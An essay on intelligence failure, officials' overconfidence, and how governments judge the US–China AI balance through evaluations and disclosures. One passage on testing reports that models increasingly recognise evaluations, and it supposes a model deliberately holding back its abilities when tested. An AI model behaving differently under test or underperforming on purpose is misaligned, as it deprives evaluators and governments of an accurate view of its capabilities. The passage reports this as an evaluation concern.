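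Even a warning that arrived could be misunderstood. Jervis (1968) retells one of Wohlstetter's examples in *Hypotheses on Misperception*. On 27 November, Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action," meaning an attack from outside. Short was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the message referred to that. Washington also wrongly believed that Short had seen the decoded Japanese diplomatic messages.

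When attacks are rare, even a fairly reliable warning sign will usually be a false alarm. Suppose that one tense month in 100 ends in an attack, and that troops mass at the border before 90% of attacks but also in 10% of the months that stay peaceful. In 10,000 such months, troops would mass 90 times before an attack and 990 times without one, so an attack would follow only about 8% of the time. An analyst who never predicts war will nearly always be right. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of being wrong only twice.

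People who raise false alarms also lose credibility. After Israel took apparently needless precautions in spring 1973, its chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Analysts can avoid this by waiting for better evidence, but that leaves less time to prepare. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the choice between warning now and waiting as a decision problem whose answer depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving.

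### Seeing what one expects

Jervis argues that people fit new evidence into their existing beliefs, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards of the wrong colour, such as red spades, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they had identified one such card, they recognised others much faster.

This habit is often reasonable. No theory fits every observation, and someone who dropped a well-supported belief whenever a report contradicted it would never learn much. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler in the 1930s, but Jervis says Churchill fitted each German action into his existing view just as Neville Chamberlain did.

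People go wrong when they count evidence as support for their view even though it fits another view equally well. In 1940 British and Norwegian officials detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic, and the first part of the route seemed to confirm this. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have started on the same route, and the invasion caught both countries by surprise.

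Jervis thinks a misperception is hardest to correct when people have no concept of what they are seeing, which can happen when the world changes quickly. A leader who has never seen AI automate research might interpret the first reports as news about commercial competition between software companies. Jervis also expects contrary evidence to change more minds when it arrives all at once, because people can explain away small exceptions one at a time. This is a reason to gather evidence about a rival into one thorough study as well as report it in daily briefings.

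Governments also tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis suggests this is partly because a government that means no harm assumes other states know this. When a rival arms itself out of fear, the government therefore mistakes that fear for ambition, as American agencies may have done in 1983. Suspicion can still be sensible if trusting a hostile state would do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

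One remedy is to try to see the situation from the rival's side, but Abbe (2026) warns in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study of how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, that this carries its own risks. Experiments in China and the United States by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) suggest that the effect of taking a rival's perspective depends on what people already believe. Someone convinced that a rival is aggressive may simply imagine its aggressive plans in more detail.

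### What leaders pay attention to

Leaders and their analysts often judge a rival from different evidence. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents on how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the United States viewed the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. In all three cases, intelligence agencies inferred the rival's intentions largely from its weapons. Leaders relied more on their own theories and on personal meetings, where they paid attention even to mood and tone of voice.

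Chamberlain put weight on Hitler's personal assurances until Germany broke them by occupying Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Reagan's private meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet intentions had changed. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist even when it took costly steps to reassure the West.

The American analysts' method was flawed too, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then treated the forecasts as evidence of those intentions. Yarhi-Milo does not find that American leaders used the National Intelligence Estimates to judge Soviet intentions in either of the Cold War cases. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said he had to keep in mind that the president had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, while Turner himself had not. Yarhi-Milo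 does not try to settle who was right, so the cases don't show that analysts judged intentions better than leaders did.

*The Damocles Delusion* finds that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling and see greater threats. Its evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the language of American officials during the Cold War. Leaders of strong countries may therefore be especially likely to trust their instincts, and leaders of a rising country may be more afraid than leaders of a declining one. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining country has the stronger reason to attack, so both sides could have a motive to act during a shift in power.

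### Pressure from above

Officials who know what a leader wants to hear may keep contrary evidence to themselves. KGB officers in London reported signs of an attack that they did not believe was coming, and an Israeli officer was reprimanded for a correct warning. Jost argues in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) that officials' candor depends on the rules that connect a leader with diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers. Regular meetings in which agencies can challenge one another give the leader better information. But they also give officials more power to threaten the leader's plans or hold on office, so some leaders accept worse information in return for political safety.

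For much of Khrushchev's rule, neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the most important Soviet advisory bodies, and officials struggled to speak candidly in crises. In 1961, when India began setting up outposts along its disputed border with China, Prime Minister Nehru's defence advisers feared Indian troops could not hold them. Nehru went ahead because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate.

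Jost calculates that since 1945 states have missed their goals in more than half of the crises they started. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* finds that the rules governing officials' access to the leader help explain most of China's crisis miscalculations between 1949 and 2012. Changing those rules might help less than this finding suggests, because a leader who shuts officials out might ignore their advice anyway.

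### Errors that reform can't remove

Betts argues that no reorganisation can prevent every intelligence failure, because evidence is ambiguous and correcting one error often causes another. In 1973 analysts disregarded signs of war that contradicted their finished assessments. During the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision-makers made the opposite mistake and focused on the latest raw reports at the expense of finished analysis, so a rule that corrected either mistake would have encouraged the other.

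Jervis recommends having someone argue for the unpopular view. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches rode high in the water on their way to Cuba, which suggested a bulky but light cargo such as missiles. Jervis thinks only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this. Betts accepts that such methods can help, but points out that they strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that a leader without expert knowledge must still choose between experts who disagree.

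After the Iraq war, a presidential commission recommended more centres where analysts would combine information from different agencies. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, reports his objection that these centres reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the paradox in Betts's work that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures will keep happening. Their frequency can still differ between governments, and if Jost is right that some are more prone to miscalculate than others, the worst have room to improve.

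### How overconfident are officials?

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, reports the largest public test of officials' judgement. The test measures *calibration*, or how closely officials' stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated official is 90% sure of each of 100 statements, about 90 of them will be true.

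Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made over 60,000 judgements while studying at four military colleges. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other bodies. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. In most groups more than 90% took part, so the sample was not limited to people who enjoy such exercises.

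Statements that officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups were overconfident. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

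Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250.

The officials knew something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit by being overconfident. Judgements made with 90% certainty that are right 57% of the time score 0.354 on average, where lower is better, while saying 57% would score 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain of every answer.

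The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were considering. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two questions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

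This could contribute to mutual optimism. If officials in two rival countries had the same bias when asked whether their own side would win, their estimates would add up to 110% even if neither had any secrets. In the earlier example, where peace was possible up to a total of 120%, the bias would use up half of the 20-point margin. Friedman suggests that analysts compare several explanations instead of asking how likely one of them is. In 2002, for example, they could have asked whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

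### What two minutes of training changed

Friedman also tested training that took two minutes on average. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been badly overconfident, saw a graph of the results, and learned that almost all of those participants would have scored better if they had been less certain. Another 643 officials took the survey without the training.

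The trained group scored 0.274 and the untrained group 0.291. The difference is about a quarter of the typical spread between individuals, which is large for two minutes' reading. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained group and someone who always answers 50%. The trained officials would still have done better, on average, by answering 50% every time.

The training made officials more cautious, which accounted for 91% of the improvement. Trained officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the others. The training did not teach them which of their beliefs were wrong.

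Each official took only one survey, so Friedman couldn't tell whether the effect would last a week. He acknowledges that the material may only have put people in a cautious frame of mind, and that officials on a course may be unusually willing to learn. The survey measured quick intuitions, and the officials had less reason to try hard than they do in their jobs. The sample included no officials from China or Russia. Measured overconfidence also depends on the questions, since a list of false statements that sound true would make almost anyone look overconfident.

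### Tournaments and real intelligence work

The Good Judgment Project ran a longer test, a forecasting tournament in which more than 2,000 members of the public made nearly a million forecasts about international politics over several years. They were also overconfident, but much less than the officials. Friedman also compares the officials with 775 people recruited through an online marketplace, who took the same survey as one of his groups. The table shows how often statements or forecasts came true.

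| Stated probability | Officials | Good Judgment Project | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The tournament used different questions, so the gap between its forecasters and the officials doesn't prove that the forecasters had better judgement. But the online participants' results suggest that a career in national security does little to prevent overconfidence. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that Friedman has found similar biases among students and financial professionals.

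The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training, and they made significantly better forecasts than the rest. The tournament tracked people over time, which Friedman's survey could not do, and showed that some training methods had lasting benefits. It also identified a small group of "superforecasters" who were consistently very accurate. In a separate study, Megan Kelly and David Mandel found that six instructional videos improved the accuracy of working intelligence analysts.

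Team members with different views can correct one another's mistakes, but those who already agree may push one another towards more extreme positions. In an experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups initially judged a rival to be more determined than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information.

Studies of real intelligence work find overconfidence less consistently. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East and found them underconfident. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found American analysts overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Friedman suggests that reviews and professional caution may offset people's natural overconfidence, and sometimes overcorrect. A service like the Canadian one might therefore do worse if it warned its analysts about overconfidence, so it would first need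 to score its own forecasts to see which way they err.

Few intelligence services give analysts systematic feedback on their accuracy. American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic accuracy data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group in Friedman's study said the idea of getting such feedback was new to them.

### Do the results apply to a rival's secret programme?

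A rival government hides its weapons programme and may spread false evidence about it, whereas anyone can look up whether NATO outspends the rest of the world. The truth about the programme may take years to come out, if it ever does, so analysts get little of the feedback that tournament forecasters learn from. The delay also gives analysts time to explain away their mistakes, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock has found experts tend to do.

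Friedman gives some reasons to expect similar errors in harder cases. The officials also made about 2,500 forecasts, including one on whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and were even more overconfident in these. First impressions also tend to influence later, more careful analysis. Still, the forecasts concerned public events whose outcomes would soon be known.

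The closest evidence comes from Nicholas Miller, who checked 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in American National Intelligence Estimates. Governments usually hide nuclear weapons programmes too. The judgements were very overconfident at first but improved over time, so analysts can learn to judge secret programmes. Those analysts had many countries and many years to learn from, but only a few countries are close to the frontier of AI, and analysts may get just one chance to judge an AI takeoff.

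Better calibration could have made estimates of the missile gap less misleading, but it wouldn't have revealed how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. In June 1961, well-calibrated analysts might have given a range wide enough to include the true number, four, and the president would have seen how little they knew.

Admitting ignorance can make war less likely even if neither side learns anything new about the other. Friedman advises officials who feel 90% sure of something to treat its chance as closer to 60%, and those who feel 10% sure to treat it as closer to 40%. Suppose two governments each give themselves a 90% chance of winning a war. The first government then puts its own chances at 90%, while the second puts them at 10%, a gap of 80 points. In the earlier example, the costs of war could cover a gap of only 20 points. If both governments follow Friedman's advice, the gap shrinks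 to 20 points and a settlement becomes just possible.

But more doubt isn't always safer. In the earlier example of two countries on nuclear alert, each had to be at least 99% sure that the other would stand down before it could safely do the same. Learning to distrust strong beliefs would make it harder to reach that level of confidence, which only better evidence could justify.

### When leaders reject sound analysis

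Betts thinks major failures result more often from leaders' psychology than from analysts missing relevant data, and he notes that leaders "often hear but dismiss correct estimates." In 1965, for example, repeated American simulations predicted that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but President Johnson escalated anyway, a problem that better-calibrated analysts would not have solved.

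Leaders sometimes don't ask for the analysis they need. According to Friedman, senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein was gone.

Making leaders accept every estimate wouldn't help. McCone was right about Cuba when his analysts were wrong, and Reagan took Soviet fear more seriously than his agencies did. Jervis suggests that decision-makers state their assumptions and predictions as explicitly as possible, and decide in advance what evidence would count against them. A leader who did this could still overrule the analysts, but would find it harder to ignore later evidence that the analysts had been right.

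## How much do governments know about the balance of power in AI?

Governments can test any AI model that a company has released, and they can use satellites to see roughly where a rival has built data centres. They know much less about a rival's unreleased models, its algorithms and how its armed forces use AI. Public estimates of how far China is behind the United States in AI range from almost nothing to a year. Even outsiders who have studied one company's internal data are unsure how fast the company is progressing.

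### What officials say

OpenAI has asked senior national security figures how they expect AI to affect relations between states. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) thank 18 people for speaking with them. Most are former American officials, including a national security adviser and a secretary of the navy, and several work at American nuclear weapons laboratories. None expressed confidence that they could predict AI's effects or that anyone knew the best response.

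Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers." Others said that understanding of AI varies among civilian and military leaders. One expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have heard what AI may do but don't believe it firmly enough to act, and they would learn more from using AI systems than from another briefing.

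Another part of the problem is that nobody can yet answer some of the most important questions. Pruet and colleagues list several, including how much AI will speed up military science and whether a country with ten times a rival's AI computing power would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. An official who has no gut feeling that AI will soon find submarines may be judging thin evidence correctly. The future of lasers and hypersonic missiles is uncertain too, but unlike with AI, there is little debate about whether they will let small groups undermine states. Pruet and colleagues worry that the wide range of opinion about AI is leading governments to put off costly preparations, and that the present calm may be a "period of false stability."

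OpenAI has an interest in one of the paper's main conclusions, that governments need more information from AI companies and should work more closely with them. One of the 18 interviewees is OpenAI's chief economist. The finding that well-placed people are deeply unsure is easier to trust, since it does little to promote AI. But the interviewees all come from American institutions, so the paper offers no direct evidence about what Chinese officials think.

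### What outsiders can see

Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Anyone can test a released model. Many Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the trained model for others to download and run, so American officials can study them on their own computers. Chinese developers can't download the leading American models, but they can send them questions and learn from the answers. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of doing this on a large scale to copy the models' abilities, a practice known as distillation.

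A count of data centres inside China would miss some of the computing power Chinese companies use, because they have also rented it in data centres elsewhere in Asia, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes. Governments also may not know which AI models are running in their own countries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

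The algorithms and unreleased models inside a data centre are hidden. A better training method can make the same data centre far more productive without changing how the building looks. Military use is also hidden, because a military can plan an operation or analyse intercepted messages on the same servers that answer customers' questions.

In earlier weapons races, analysts learned a lot from what they did not find, such as German bomb factories or Soviet missiles at suspected sites. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre while leaving outsiders almost nothing to observe. If it could, the lack of visible laboratories and test sites would no longer be good evidence that a rival has no weapons programme.

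### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Satellite photographs could settle the dispute over the missile gap because launchers are easy to recognise and analysts knew roughly what each missile would do. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting." A company can run one AI model as a single copy or as thousands, depending on how many chips it has. The model can also solve harder problems if the company gives it more computing power to reason before it answers. A rival therefore cannot measure the model's strength once and treat it as fixed.

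Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that are closer to a count of launchers. "National Inference Compute" is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time its government needs to redirect computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with many scattered data centres might be weaker in a crisis than one with fewer that its armed forces can use immediately. Both measures are useful, but analysts can apply the first only if they can already judge the quality of the output.

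### How capable are the best models?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI capability. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

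The measurements have wide margins of error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. The top is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. Most estimates of the gap between the United States and China are smaller than that. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because some of the error affects both equally, but it doesn't show how strong either one is.

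The tasks are also unusual in that a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates inside companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These tasks are roughly a tenth as long as those that AI completes half the time in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a good case about current abilities, but his argument that progress is slow is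 weaker, because OpenAI's success rate on these tasks doubled from 23% in March.

METR's tasks are more useful to a government worried about a rival's ability to do something with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, while OpenAI's figures are more useful to one worried about how soon AI could run a research programme without people.

Another problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (in Chinese) reports that Anthropic's newer and larger models score better on the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this result. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use. If a model held back its abilities for the same reason, a government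 testing it would underestimate its developer's capabilities.

### Measures from inside the companies

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be a useful assistant (lower is better). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's own figures in response. Companies rarely share such data, but anyone can now read these figures, including officials in Beijing.

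Loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, which has produced much of the recent progress. In an example from Kaplan's article, listed by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. An analyst who ranked the models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, although o1 was stronger.

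Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into different units and test their models on different texts. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure only because it splits text as OpenAI does and had access to OpenAI's test set.

Analysts without inside figures often estimate how many calculations a company used to train a model. Kaplan says that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the world's most capable, used fewer than 10^26 calculations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that recent gains came largely from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Rules that apply only above 10^26 calculations could therefore miss some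 strong models, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

Outsiders can see a rival's computing power better than any other part of its AI strength. But an analyst who assumes that a strong model needs a huge training run will underestimate a country with fewer chips and better methods. American analysts made a similar mistake in the 1940s, when they used the known supply of Soviet uranium ore to estimate the date of the first Soviet bomb.

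On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large data centres. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said this only of "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. Monitoring large data centres would also still reveal something, because they remain important for running many copies of a model.

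### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the balance of power in AI depend heavily on the test used. In July 2026, an index by the research company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world for general ability. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), published by American and British government institutes, included a test of whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A government that relied on the general ranking could have overestimated Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

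The general rankings disagree too. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in early October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure came from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. But if these are percentages of a perfect score, the Chinese model fell short by 18.9 points, 14% more than the American model's 16.6. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting a wide gap on the Artificial Analysis index, though part of the change came from new tests in the index.

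Other analysts state the gap between the United States and China in months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a gap of 6 to 7 months between a leading Chinese model and one of Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the American lead is usually no more than 6 to 12 months, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026).

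| Reported in 2026 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | American and British test of hacking ability | Kimi K3 32.2%, top US models 76.2% on average |
| September | CNAS estimate | China 3 to 12 months behind |
| October | LiveBench | DeepSeek 81.1, Anthropic 83.4 |
| November | Artificial Analysis index | Best Chinese model 47, best US model 65 |
| November | Epoch AI estimate | Chinese model 6 to 7 months behind |
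| November | Amodei's estimate | Usually no more than 6 to 12 months |

These figures suggest that in late 2026 American companies had the better released models, probably by several months. When progress is fast, several months can be a large gap in capability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a country six and a half months behind has models that can handle tasks only about 30% as long as the leader's models can.

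The figures also leave out unreleased models. Suppose released Chinese models are six months behind American ones. If only the leading American company has an unreleased model, and it is four months ahead of the company's public one, the real gap is ten months. If only its Chinese rival has an unreleased model with the same lead over its public one, the gap is two months. Neither government can rule out the case in which only the other country's company is holding back a model.

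Copying also makes the gap harder to interpret. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation, which several Chinese companies deny. If the committee is right, China's models are better evidence of how well it can follow than of whether it could take the lead. They might also fall further behind if American companies get better at preventing distillation.

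### From better models to national power

A country can have the best models and get little military benefit from them. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. According to the CNAS report, Chinese models were already good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but China's armed forces had not deployed them widely because the models used too much energy and responded too slowly.

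China may do better in civilian use. CNAS found that some Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones, and that companies were adopting them in manufacturing, energy and car-making. A country that is six months behind in model quality could still gain more economically if its factories adopt AI sooner. The extra industrial strength might matter more than the lead in models over a decade, but hardly at all over a few months of very fast progress. The two countries could therefore disagree about who is ahead partly because they expect progress at different speeds.

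A sudden loss of relative strength gives a country more reason to attack than a gradual one, so it matters whether the benefits of AI grow smoothly with computing power or arrive in jumps. Pruet and colleagues think a jump could come in planning. Suppose one side's AI can reliably think 10 moves ahead and the other's only 8. If a trap becomes apparent only after 9 moves, the first side can set it and the second can't see it. If the trap takes 15 moves to appear, neither side can see it and the difference doesn't matter.

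Military consequences also depend on factors that no test of AI models measures, including how the other side responds. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that the field makes a century's progress by 2040. This could expose missile submarines that navies expect to use for decades. But if Fearon is right about decoys and other countermeasures, better sensors would not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues add that some analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly, while ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they become weapons.

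### What governments can see inside the companies

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This helps officials learn what the public is about to get, but it helps less with models that companies use internally for a long time before release or never release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so other governments can't easily tell how much the US government knows.

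Independent testers depend on the companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this with the stricter independence of bank examiners. In the most thorough outside study so far, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They could see data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed staff.

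Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times using one index, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 once it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

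METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The public therefore has METR's conclusions without the main reasons for them, and a rival government has even less cause to accept those conclusions.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. In informal polls, for instance, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A government whose spies stole only the poll results could be badly misled, and even one with all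 the data would have to interpret it.

### What leaders believe about AI

American leaders publicly express both confidence and fear of losing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is ahead and will stay there. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

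Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* how worry in the United States about China's AI progress persists despite evidence of an American lead. Qian heard people in Washington say that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Tests had shown Chinese models months behind throughout the previous year, yet commentators kept saying that China was catching up. Qian thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Some of their worry is reasonable, because tests of released models can't rule out a hidden advantage, but Qian's account suggests that a more accurate estimate of the gap would not be enough to calm it.

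The evidence about Chinese leaders is thinner. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." In public, China stresses practical uses. At a 2026 conference in Shanghai, it spoke of AI strengthening every industry and helping poorer countries catch up, according to Huxiu's introduction to the CNAS report. Shortly before Xi Jinping's expected visit to Washington in September, The Korea Times reported that Chinese officials had also warned that AI threatens security and governance. The House Homeland Security Committee believes China gives away open-weight models so that other countries will come to depend on them. Both accounts could be true, since a government can seek commercial influence through AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

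Public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of AI and play down its own ambitions whether or not it is racing. How China uses its scarce chips would be better evidence, because using them for one purpose means giving up another. The Business Times describes a price war in a Chinese market with more than 1,100 large language models. That looks more like commercial competition than a single national project, although a secret programme could exist alongside it.

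The United States and China may interpret the same published estimate differently. Chinese readers on Huxiu get the same estimate of the gap as Americans do, but the introduction there presents the CNAS report as the work of American hawks who want to justify suppressing China, and asks readers to approach it critically.

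## What research could give leaders an accurate picture, and how would it reach them?

Cotton-Barratt thinks much of the danger in an AI takeoff is that events will move too fast for decision-makers to keep up, so they will act on partly wrong ideas about their situation. The obvious response is to give them good strategic analysis. Scientific panels, intelligence agencies and defence committees already report on AI, but the international panels say little about the balance of power between states, and the official bodies that study it work in secret or for one side. AI tools could answer leaders' questions much faster. The best now forecast about as well as top human forecasters, though mostly on questions unlike those a takeoff would raise.

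### The proposal and its critics

Cotton-Barratt accepts that misunderstandings might sometimes lead to better outcomes, but thinks deliberately hiding information would be an unreliable strategy. A pause in AI development could help if governments timed it well and used it to reach a common view of their situation. A badly used pause might make things worse, because some states could continue in secret or progress could be more explosive afterwards.

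The reader who objected that officials hold most of the relevant information also expected events to move too fast for outsiders to contribute much, and expected leaders to defer mostly to national security officials. The reader thought that people in AI had more influence over how AI develops. Cotton-Barratt replied only that the task is simple to state, not that it is easy.

Governments hold a smaller share of the secrets about AI than they did about missiles, because companies hold many of them. METR's researchers, for example, saw data at Anthropic that no foreign government could get from public sources. Leaders also don't always defer to their officials. In Yarhi-Milo's cases, they often trusted their own theories and personal impressions more than their intelligence agencies. Outside analysts might still do best to write for the officials who draft a leader's briefings, since a head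 of government is unlikely to read a long report.

The speed of AI progress is harder to deal with. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between one annual report and the next. Researchers can keep up only if they focus on questions whose answers don't depend on the latest model.

### Scientific panels

At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments asked for a shared body of evidence on AI. This led to a series of reports chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has more than 30 writers and reviews what the most capable AI systems can do, what new risks they create and how to manage those risks. The team published two shorter updates between the editions. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents the first, on capabilities,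 in *First key update* (2025). The second, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), covers safeguards.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the second edition. The United States, which had supported the first, did not. The advisers gave only technical feedback and the writers had the final say, so governments could not block unwelcome findings. But governments have not committed themselves to the findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the main United Nations climate change reports line by line, which is slow but lets each government know what the others have accepted.

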